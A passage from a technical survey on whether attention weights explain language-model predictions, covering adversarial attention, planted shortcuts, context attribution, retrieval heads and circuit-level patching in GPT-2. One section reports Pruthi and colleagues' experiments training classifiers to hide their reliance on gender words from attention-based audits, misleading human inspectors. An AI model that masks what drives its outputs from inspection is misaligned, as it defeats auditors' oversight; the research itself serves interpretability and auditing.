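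Sometimes the alternative weights also highlight a reasonable basis for the prediction. In one question-answering text, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights highlighted "garden" in Sandra's sentence, the adversarial weights highlighted it in John's, and the output changed by only 0.003. Either word supplies the right answer. Similarly, if a review calls a film both dull and lazy, moving the weight from one word to the other may leave the rating unchanged, although both words are good reasons for it.

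In the film review, by contrast, no reader would accept "was" as a reason for the prediction. But the shuffled and adversarial tests kept every vector fixed, and the vector at "was" may have contained information about "waste". The model could therefore depend on "waste" without needing a large weight at its position. Testing whether "waste" mattered requires ablating the word itself.

The two sides disagree less about whether an explanation must be unique than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but would want the model to highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the uniqueness requirement for explanations that only need to be plausible. They accept it as reasonable if the weights are supposed to show which words were responsible for the prediction, which is what a developer looking for a bug needs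 to know.

### Must attention agree with gradients?

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this test, but later researchers did not. Neely argues in *Order in the Court* (2021) that a rank correlation can't measure the quality of an explanation unless someone knows the true ranking. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that explanation methods agree poorly with each other, especially on transformers. In two of its examples, tau averaged 0.01 and 0.05 across all methods. If the methods agree this poorly, attention's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention.

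Some of the disagreement comes from Kendall's tau, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose a text has five words, with attention weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Another method gives the same words scores of 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both methods score the first word far above the rest, but tau is -0.2 because the four minor words are in reverse order. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.998. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson correlation for this reason.

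Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this objection. If minor words were the whole problem, they should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but the tau between those two measures was on average more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out. The averaging encoder was tested on the same kinds of texts, with just as many minor words, and its weights agreed much better with both measures. These results are good evidence that attention was a worse guide to important words in the recurrent classifiers. Poor agreement would be weaker evidence in a transformer, where few methods agree with each other.

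For a developer, the low correlations with leave-one-out are more worrying than those with gradients, because leave-one-out measures a word's effect on the prediction directly, by removing the word.

### Can one change the weights alone?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the connection that made them informative. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats the point and adds that a model with altered weights does not correspond to any valid trained model. If this is right, Jain and Wallace's tests on altered models reveal little about the original model.

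The objection is strongest when altering the weights changes the output, because the damage alone might explain the change. Jain and Wallace usually found that the final layer returned almost the same prediction even when they gave it an unfamiliar mixture of vectors. That result is harder to explain by damage, and it shows that, with these vectors, the prediction did not depend on which of them received the weight.

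Finding alternative attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged does not show that the model could produce those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this fairly by training an adversarial model whose parts all learned together. On IMDb, the adversary almost completely succeeded in producing different weights while keeping the predictions similar, so the objection fails there. It was less successful on Diabetes, the dataset where the original classifier depended most on its attention weights.

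Grimsley (2020) takes the objection further, using ideas from the philosophy of science to argue that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. According to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), the reason is that the link between attention and output can't be isolated from the rest of the model. This problem would also apply to the heat map, since nobody could say that a large weight on "waste" caused the negative rating without isolating the effect of the weights.

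### Translation, sentence pairs and transformers

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth et al., 2019) suggested that both sides had been testing the wrong tasks. In a classifier that reads one text, a word's score depends only on its own vector and on fixed parameters. The paper compares this to a gate, which lets more or less of each vector through. When a model compares two texts or translates a sentence, the score also depends on the other text or on the translation so far, so the weights can be higher for the words that are relevant to it.

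They ran the uniform-weights test on all three kinds of task. On single texts, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points. On SNLI, where the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%. On a translation dataset, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.3 to 20.9. When they imposed uniform weights only after training, BLEU fell to 1.9.

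The SNLI result follows largely from the model's design, so it is weaker evidence for attention than it looks. The final layer received only a weighted average of the first sentence. The second sentence could influence the answer only by changing the weights, so making them uniform removed its influence entirely. Accuracy was then 33.9%, about what random guessing among three labels would give. The weights were therefore essential, but this doesn't establish that the words with the largest weights were the reasons for the answer.

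Shuffling the attention weights after training gave a similar contrast. In a sample of film reviews, the model was right 91% of the time with the original weights and 84% with shuffled ones. On a question-answering task, the figures were 98% and 24%. The placement of large weights therefore mattered much more for answering questions than for rating reviews. These results agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that one should first check whether a task needs attention.

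Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in transformers, one layer after another. Performance dropped substantially on every type of task, including those with a single input text. This makes sense because each position in a transformer has its own query, so the attention is no longer comparable to a gate. In translation, performance dropped most when the shuffling disrupted the flow of information from the source sentence to the translation.

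These experiments show that transformers need their attention patterns, but not that a particular large weight explains a particular prediction, because the researchers shuffled whole layers at once. The damage objection is stronger here than against Jain and Wallace, since the outputs did change. A model that receives scrambled vectors from several layers may fail for many reasons, whether or not its original top pairs were good explanations.

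### What the dispute settled

By the end of 2019, both sides agreed that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction in some classifiers, and that attention weights in recurrent models correlate poorly with other measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their own results should caution anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation of a decision. AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) describes their position as a warning against any single verdict on attention, and encourages researchers to run the tests on their own tasks. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes that no guarantee about attention explanations holds across tasks.

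On this evidence, a large attention weight is not enough to show that a word was responsible for a prediction, and finding other weights that produce the same output is not enough to rule it out. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the main lesson is still that different sets of weights can produce the same output.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Bibal and colleagues note that most papers in the debate tested only one or two tasks, often with different models, and that few examined layers with many heads. Dangal and Shakya point out that the early studies mostly used encoder models for classification, whereas today's language models generate text. A classifier with one attention layer has no later heads that could compensate for a change, so the same test on one head of a language model could give a very different result.

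Mixing information between words before the attention layer makes attention weights less reliable. Jain and Wallace found this with the averaging encoder, and Serrano and Smith found it by changing how far the encoder mixed words. Bibal and colleagues describe two attempts to fix the problem. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs to make the vectors at different words less alike, and Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained recurrent models to keep each vector closer to its own word. Both reported more faithful attention weights.

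Making the weights sparser, so that fewer words stand out, does not have the same benefit. Meister and colleagues (2021), also in the review, found that sparser attention generally agreed less with other explanation methods. A heat map that highlights three words instead of thirty is easier to read, but it may not show more accurately which words the model used.

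## Tests against a known answer: planted shortcuts, removed passages and human users

Most tests in the 2019 dispute compared attention weights with gradients or leave-one-out scores, but nobody knew which words had determined a prediction. Other researchers know the answer in advance because they train a classifier on data in which only certain words indicate the label. They then check how much attention those words receive.

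### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on words they needed. In one task, a model read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men. The researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made words like "she" and "Mr." a strong clue.

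They called such words impermissible and added a penalty to the training loss for attending to them:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of impermissible words and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$. The penalty is $2.3\lambda$ if these words receive 0.9 of the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they receive 0.01. It applies only to the weights, so a model can avoid it if it can use the words in another way.

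The table shows three of the tasks, with $\lambda = 0.1$. In the second task, the labels came from the pronouns alone. In the third, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia followed each sentence from a film review, and every word of the review sentence was impermissible. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the share of attention on the impermissible words in brackets. For BERT, the share is averaged over heads.

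| Task and model | Without the words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (almost 0) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (almost 0) |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (almost 0) |

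In most rows, the attention on the impermissible words nearly disappeared and the accuracy barely changed. The gender task is the clearest case, because a model can't reach 100% without the pronouns. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on film reviews, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it had too few parameters to satisfy both goals. Another LSTM, which predicted university admissions from reference letters, dropped to 74.2% under a stronger penalty. It had scored 74.7% without the applicants' ranks and percentiles, so it may have stopped using them.

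To find out how the models did this, the researchers set the weights on the gender words to zero after training. The LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so its encoder must have copied the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model, with no encoder to move information between words, fell to about 50%. It had still been using the gender words, offsetting their tiny weights with much longer vectors. Ranking words by output size would therefore reveal the simpler model's reliance on gender words, but not the LSTM's.

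An auditor might also check BERT one head at a time. When the researchers penalised the largest weight in any head instead of the average, that weight fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001% on the occupation task, and accuracy stayed at 97.1%. Someone who inspects a model for bias therefore can't rely on its attention weights without knowing how the developer trained it. Developers who debug their own models don't have this problem, since they haven't trained them to produce misleading attention weights.

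### Shortcuts in the training data

Attention can miss the decisive words even after ordinary training. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else in the text could predict the label, so a classifier with over 97% accuracy must have used the articles. The classifier was an LSTM with one attention layer, like those in the 2019 dispute.

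Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. Someone who printed the top words for this model would probably not have discovered the shortcut.

In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the decisive articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the meaningless ones received 12.6%. When the decisive articles were in the first half, one model put almost all its attention on them, but that pattern did not hold up when the researchers repeated the training.

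The encoder may again have spread information about each article to the words around it. Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some words and pass only those to the classifier. In the simple version, all but one of these models found the articles almost perfectly, but in the harder version some also selected meaningless articles.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of this kind on four families of methods designed to measure the importance of input words. They left out attention because earlier work had cast doubt on it. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and made the label depend on one token, on two tokens together, or on the order of two tokens. A model trained on the original and modified texts was almost always right on new texts with the shortcut, while one trained only on the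 original texts was right 50% of the time. This confirmed that the first model used the shortcut.

The next table shows precision, the share of shortcut tokens that a method ranked at the top. Each range covers three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
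| Gradient times input | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.00 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of a text. The other three methods all start from the same gradient, yet on BERT one of them was nearly perfect and another usually missed more than half of the tokens. A method that found every one-token shortcut in the LSTM could still fail when the shortcut was a pair of tokens. These results give a developer a good method for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT, but they don't show that gradient methods are reliable in general.

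### Removing passages from a prompt

Planting a shortcut in a large language model is hard because it requires retraining the model. Researchers can instead remove parts of a prompt and measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. If the prompt contains ten passages and a question, they can rank the passages by the effect of removing each one and compare that ranking with the attention weights.

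Removing one passage at a time is not enough when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 1 if either passage is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. If we remove a random half of the passages on each run, the answer has probability 1 when the first passage stays and 0.5 on average when it is gone, so the first passage gets a score of 0.5, and so does the second.

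Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use random removals in this way. They describe each run by numbers $v_k$, which are 1 if passage $k$ stays and 0 if it goes, and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{f}(v) = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

The coefficient $w_k$ is the score of passage $k$. A passage is removed by stopping every head in every layer from attending to it. The fit needs at least 32 runs for each answer, and the experiments used up to 256.

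They then tested whether attention could replace these runs. The simplest approach averages the weights over all heads and layers, then adds them up for each passage. *ContextCite* (2024), an earlier study led by Cohen-Wang, had found this average almost as good as removal for some models and very inaccurate for others. The average still did better in that study than other attention-based methods, including attention rollout.

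In the 2025 study, the average did badly on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. One question asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in an American football game. The model correctly answered 21 yards and listed all three of his kicks. The average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, but head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the text.

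This suggests keeping the heads separate and learning how much to rely on each one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the method AT2. If $A_{hk}$ is the total weight that head $h$ puts on passage $k$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, then the score is

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_h \theta_h A_{hk}$$

They chose the coefficients $\theta_h$ to predict the effects of removal on 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. A new answer then needs no removals. Compared with using 32 runs per answer, this approach takes fewer runs in total after about 2,000 answers.

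AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method on all three models tested, and was about as good as removing passages and rerunning the model many times per answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain enough information to predict which passages affect an answer, at least in these models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. This is the strongest evidence in favour of attention weights so far, but it applies to a combination of heads that researchers had calibrated against ablation, and does not support relying on a list of the largest weights.

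Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 scores to shorten prompts. In the HotpotQA dataset, each question requires two passages, and the prompt also contains several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest scores improved the model's answers, and it helped more than selecting passages by average attention or by a removal method that used 32 runs.

Removal gives a low score to any passage that repeats what the model already knows, which weakens it as a reference. Random removals don't fix this, because the model keeps its own knowledge on every run. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, built a benchmark to measure the effect. It has 1,987 questions about cybersecurity, each with three excerpts from documents used to fine-tune the model and three from documents the model had not been trained on. They tested four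 methods, none based on attention, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning. For LLaMA 3 8B, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model had already learned its content. But the low score is correct for a developer who wants to know whether deleting the passage would change the answer. So when a passage gets strong attention but removing it has no effect, the attention weights are not necessarily wrong. The model may have processed the passage but been able to answer without it.

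### Why a few heads do better than all of them

Averaging over heads usually removes noise, but only if the errors differ from head to head. Many heads put weight on the first token or on nearby words whatever the question is. The average keeps this shared pattern and can hide the signal from the few heads that attend to the right passage.

Language models do have small groups of heads like this. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. They counted how often each head put its largest weight on the token the model was about to write. They called a head a retrieval head if it did this for at least 10% of the hidden sentence's tokens. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified in each model, and roughly half to three quarters never did it.

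Because this definition relies on attention, it doesn't show that the heads affect the model's answers, so Wu and colleagues tested this by masking them. With 50 retrieval heads masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the hidden sentence, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. Masking retrieval heads also made a Mistral model worse at answering questions about news articles and at reasoning step by step, but made little difference when the model answered directly from memory.

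When a model copied the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place, whereas when it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token. A developer who knows which heads these are can use their attention weights to tell whether the model retrieved the wrong passage or none.

A model can use a text without copying it word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, chose heads by how much attention they put on the relevant passages while reading the question. They needed only 70 examples from a realistic task and kept 16 or 32 heads per model, about 1% to 2% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 retrieval heads. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely at finding hidden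 sentences, a much larger effect than masking the retrieval heads.

They compared their selection with a method that uses all the heads, on a test of memory for long conversations. The figures show how much of the relevant material was among the ten passages with the most attention:

| Model | All heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 91.8% |
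| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.2% | 88.3% |

The gain was much smaller when the models sorted search results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score was 48.5 with all heads and 49.7 with the selected ones. So averaging over all heads doesn't always lose much of the signal, though it did in the largest model. Both methods also subtract the attention each passage receives when the question is just "N/A", which removes some of the attention unrelated to the question.

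These scores measure agreement with human labels of which passages are relevant, and those may not be the passages the model used. A model could attend to the right passage and still answer from memory. The scores therefore support using the selected heads to search for passages more directly than using them to explain answers. The masking experiments show that the heads matter in general, but only a test like removing a passage can show whether it affected a particular answer.

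Selecting heads has become common. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model generates text, uses the query-focused heads because they work across many kinds of task. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) looks for the sources of answers in long documents with text and images. It scores each head by how much more the head attends to the true source than to the whole document, with higher scores for heads whose attention is concentrated.

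*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined 50 linguistic phenomena across four translation models and found that some heads help with many of them and that several heads often do the same job. The weights of a selected head can therefore be a good guide to what a model uses even if the model would translate just as well without that head.

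### Attention or a method built for the purpose

Most papers on attention as explanation aim to tell a developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that attention is the wrong tool for this. Saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, are designed for it and, unlike attention weights, cover the whole path from input to output. Researchers even used gradients to judge attention, and if gradients are good enough for that, a developer could use them directly.

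Bastings and Filippova also distinguish two meanings of "importance". Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and saliency is how much the input contributed to the output. Suppose the output is $3a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$. The output is three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but $a$ contributes only 0.3 while $b$ contributes 2. Gradients measure sensitivity and gradients multiplied by the input measure saliency, but attention weights measure neither.

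The usual defense of attention is that it takes less compute. Bastings and Filippova considered one extra backward pass a small addition, which is true for a short film review, but the difference matters more for long prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 was more than eight times as fast as a backward pass and more than twice as fast as a forward pass. These figures include the time to recompute the weights that fast attention software discards, but not the 64,000 training runs. Averaging raw weights takes just as little compute and needs no training, but its accuracy depends too much on the model.

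AT2 also did better than the gradient method, which suggests that attention is not always the poorer choice. This is still consistent with Bastings and Filippova's main point, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues built AT2 to measure the input's effect and trained it on that effect. They compared it with only one simple gradient score, and better purpose-built methods exist. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested AttnLRP and a related relevance-propagation method on 60 language model failures. Changing the tokens they ranked highest fixed every failure, compared with 96.7% for gradients. Gradients also tended to highlight irrelevant words such as "Japan", where AttnLRP picked out the instruction that governed the answer.

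Saliency methods need checking too. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known test on image classifiers in which researchers gave some models random parameters and trained others on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods they tried fully passed. Most of the rest produced similar pictures for working and useless models, although later work found that the result depends partly on the task. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their planted image shortcuts. The best method, SHAP, gave an average of 69% of the credit to the altered part of an image, which should have received nearly all of it.

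A developer with access to the model can therefore treat Bastings and Filippova's argument as a good default, but has to choose the saliency method carefully. The developer can plant a simple shortcut in a copy of the training data, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, to test whether the chosen method works on that kind of model, and can test attention the same way.

### What people conclude from highlighted words

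Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a list of weights. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The students saw 50 examples from each of three models and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. All three models relied on gender words to reach about 96% accuracy.

| Model | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Trust in the highlights, from 1 to 4 |
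|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The students distrusted the adversarial model because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. The penalised model misled them more, because it still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine" and they trusted it almost as much as the ordinary model.

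Three people are a small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the difference between 66% and 0% is large. The ordinary model's attention weights did alert the students to a real bias, which partly supports using attention. But the result doesn't show that the students picked out the right biographies, because nobody had established which individual predictions depended on gender. Removing the gender words lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, so the model could probably have classified many of those biographies without them.

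Highlights can help people even if they don't describe the model's reasoning. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with supervised attention than with random highlights or ordinary, unsupervised attention. In supervised attention, the training data also specify what the model should attend to. The resulting weights can point a reader to the relevant part of a text, but a developer looking for errors can't assume they show how the model reached its decision, because they were trained to look right.

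*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads a description of a court case and predicts which statutes apply. For each statute, the model computes separate attention weights over the sentences of the case and presents the sentences with the most weight as the reason for its prediction. It computes each sentence's vector separately, so information can't leak between sentences before the attention layer the way it did in the LSTMs. This makes the weights a more reliable record of which sentences the model used.

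Pawar and colleagues suggest that lawyers could discard a predicted statute when its explanation makes no sense. This would catch errors where the model relied on an irrelevant sentence, but not wrong predictions shown with a sensible one. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study were most easily misled when the highlighted words looked reasonable.

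## Interventions on attention in language models

A developer can test one query-key pair from a printed list of attention weights without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. A script runs the prompt twice, altering one step of the computation the second time, and compares the logits. Nothing else differs, so the alteration must have caused any change in the logits.

### Ablation, knockout and patching

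Ablating a head tests the head's whole effect on a prompt. The simplest method replaces the head's output with zeros, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over similar prompts, which removes only what varies between those prompts. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from an unrelated text. If the logit of the answer drops, the head mattered, but any of its query-key pairs could be responsible.

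Attention knockout tests the effect of a chosen query-key pair by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions. The other weights in the row then grow, so the result combines the loss of one key with extra attention to the rest. Blocking the pair may change very little if an earlier layer has already copied the information to a third position or if another head also moves it, because knockout leaves those routes open.

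Patching tests what information an attention head carried. It needs a second prompt that differs from the first in a known way, such as a changed name. The experimenter saves the head's output on the second prompt and inserts it into a run on the first. If the model's answer shifts towards the one that fits the second prompt, the head carried information about the difference. Patching can't detect information that the two prompts share. If both contain a repeated name, it will miss a head that only signals that some name occurred twice.

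Each of these operations normally measures a total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later layers. The direct effect of a head is the part that reaches the logits without passing through a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate this direct effect. They patched one head, held every other head at its original output, and recomputed only the feed-forward parts and layer normalisation. The same technique can send the patched output to the queries, keys or values of one later head, so a researcher can trace an answer back through the model one step at a time.

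### One pair, opposite effects

Wang and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The model had to continue texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

Suppose a developer prints each head's attention row for the final "to". In heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), "to" attends strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 over many such sentences. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the correct name, so all five rows would seem to explain the answer.

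A path patching experiment replaced each attention head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large increase. The first three, called name movers, raise the logit of the name they attend to, and the other two lower it.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by passing the vector at a name through each head's OV circuit and converting the result to logits. For each name mover, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name reached the top five only after they reversed the sign of the output, and then it did so 98% of the time.

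### Tracing the attention back

The sentence contains two names, so something must make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found that four heads mattered (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

These four heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. This attention helps the model answer "Mary" by steering later heads away from "John", though someone reading the list would probably count the pair as support for "John".

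| Heads | Attention from the final "to" | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary", 0.59 on average | Raise it directly |
| 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary", strongly | Lower it directly |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John", 0.51 on average | Raise it by steering the name movers |

To find out what the four heads pass on, the researchers patched in their outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name the outputs marked as repeated, and others changed where the first "John" appeared to be. The logit differences were:

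| Information about the repeated name | Correct position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | -3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. When both were inverted, the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". Attention weights alone could not have shown this, because the four heads pass on the position of the first "John" without ever attending to it. They get that position from earlier heads that attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the word after it. Some of those earlier heads are induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads such as 4.11, the head that looked like a syntax head in Vig and Belinkov's measurements.

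The full explanation involves 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything else in the attention layers, these heads retained 87% of the logit difference. The explanation also led them to a bug. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

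The account is still incomplete. The researchers searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. So some part of the model outside the circuit must help with the task, at least after ablation.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small on ordinary text to explain why the head can lower the logit of the right answer. After "All's fair in love and", the model's early layers favour "love" because it has already occurred. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

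The query in head 10.7 therefore matches the word the model is about to predict, which may be unrelated to the word at the query position. In the sentence about the store, the name movers in layer 9 raise the logit for "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account first on the model's parameters and then on real text. In the parameters, 84.7% of vocabulary items were among the ten whose logits fell most when head 10.7 attended to them. For 95.7% of items, a query predicting the item matched that item's key better than any other key. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78% of cases.

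In their last test, McDougall and colleagues removed all of head 10.7's output except the part that came from the words the model was predicting most strongly and lowered those words' logits. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. Few interpretations of an attention head have this much support, because most cover a single task. The result justifies reading a large attention weight in 10.7 as a sign that the model was about to repeat a word, although the researchers can't predict exactly how strongly the head will act in a given context.

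The same heads can be useful in another task. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studies prompts that state something false, so the model must either repeat the statement or recall the fact. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 promoted the false word, while 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for almost 70% of the total opposition to it. All the influential heads attended to the same word, as they did with "Mary". A developer who disabled 10.7 because it lowered the score of the right name would also remove a head that helps keep the model from copying false claims.

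### Which pairs carry a fact

To complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to find when each part reaches the last position. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

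"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete factual statements. It blocked the last position from attending to the subject in every head at once, over a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore collects information about the relation first and the subject later.

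Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's output at the last position to logits to find the layer's top token. In GPT-2, this token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. The figure fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to earlier words outside the subject. It was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token.

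A list of top pairs for this prompt might show "by" attending to "Music", which wouldn't suggest "Apple" to a reader who didn't know the answer. The early feed-forward layers had already added information about the company to the vector at "Music". Cancelling ten of those layers reduced the share of subject-related words in the vector's top 50 by about 88%, while cancelling ten attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Even with the added information, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before the attention layer brought it to the top. The pair mattered, but much of the answer's selection happened in the heads' OV circuits.

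The finding about feed-forward layers may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than feed-forward layers do at the last token of the subject.

Geva and colleagues blocked a range of layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer. Blocking a range tests a route through the model more reliably, but it can't identify a single query-key pair in one head. A developer could use it to narrow down the layers, then block single heads within them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also ablated attention over windows of layers, and found that the important attention for negation was in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

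The effect of blocking an attention path also depends on the question and the model. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) blocked attention from the answer options in multiple-choice prompts to the passage above them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 49.6% on RACE-H, a reading test, but only from 96.3% to 89.9% on the science questions of SciQ, probably because the model already knew many of the answers. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on SciQ fell from 83.6% to 25.6%.

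### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. This test alone would make the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer look almost irrelevant. Path patching after the ablation showed that other heads had taken over. The researchers identified eight of them as backup name movers, and even head 10.7 now slightly raised the correct name's logit.

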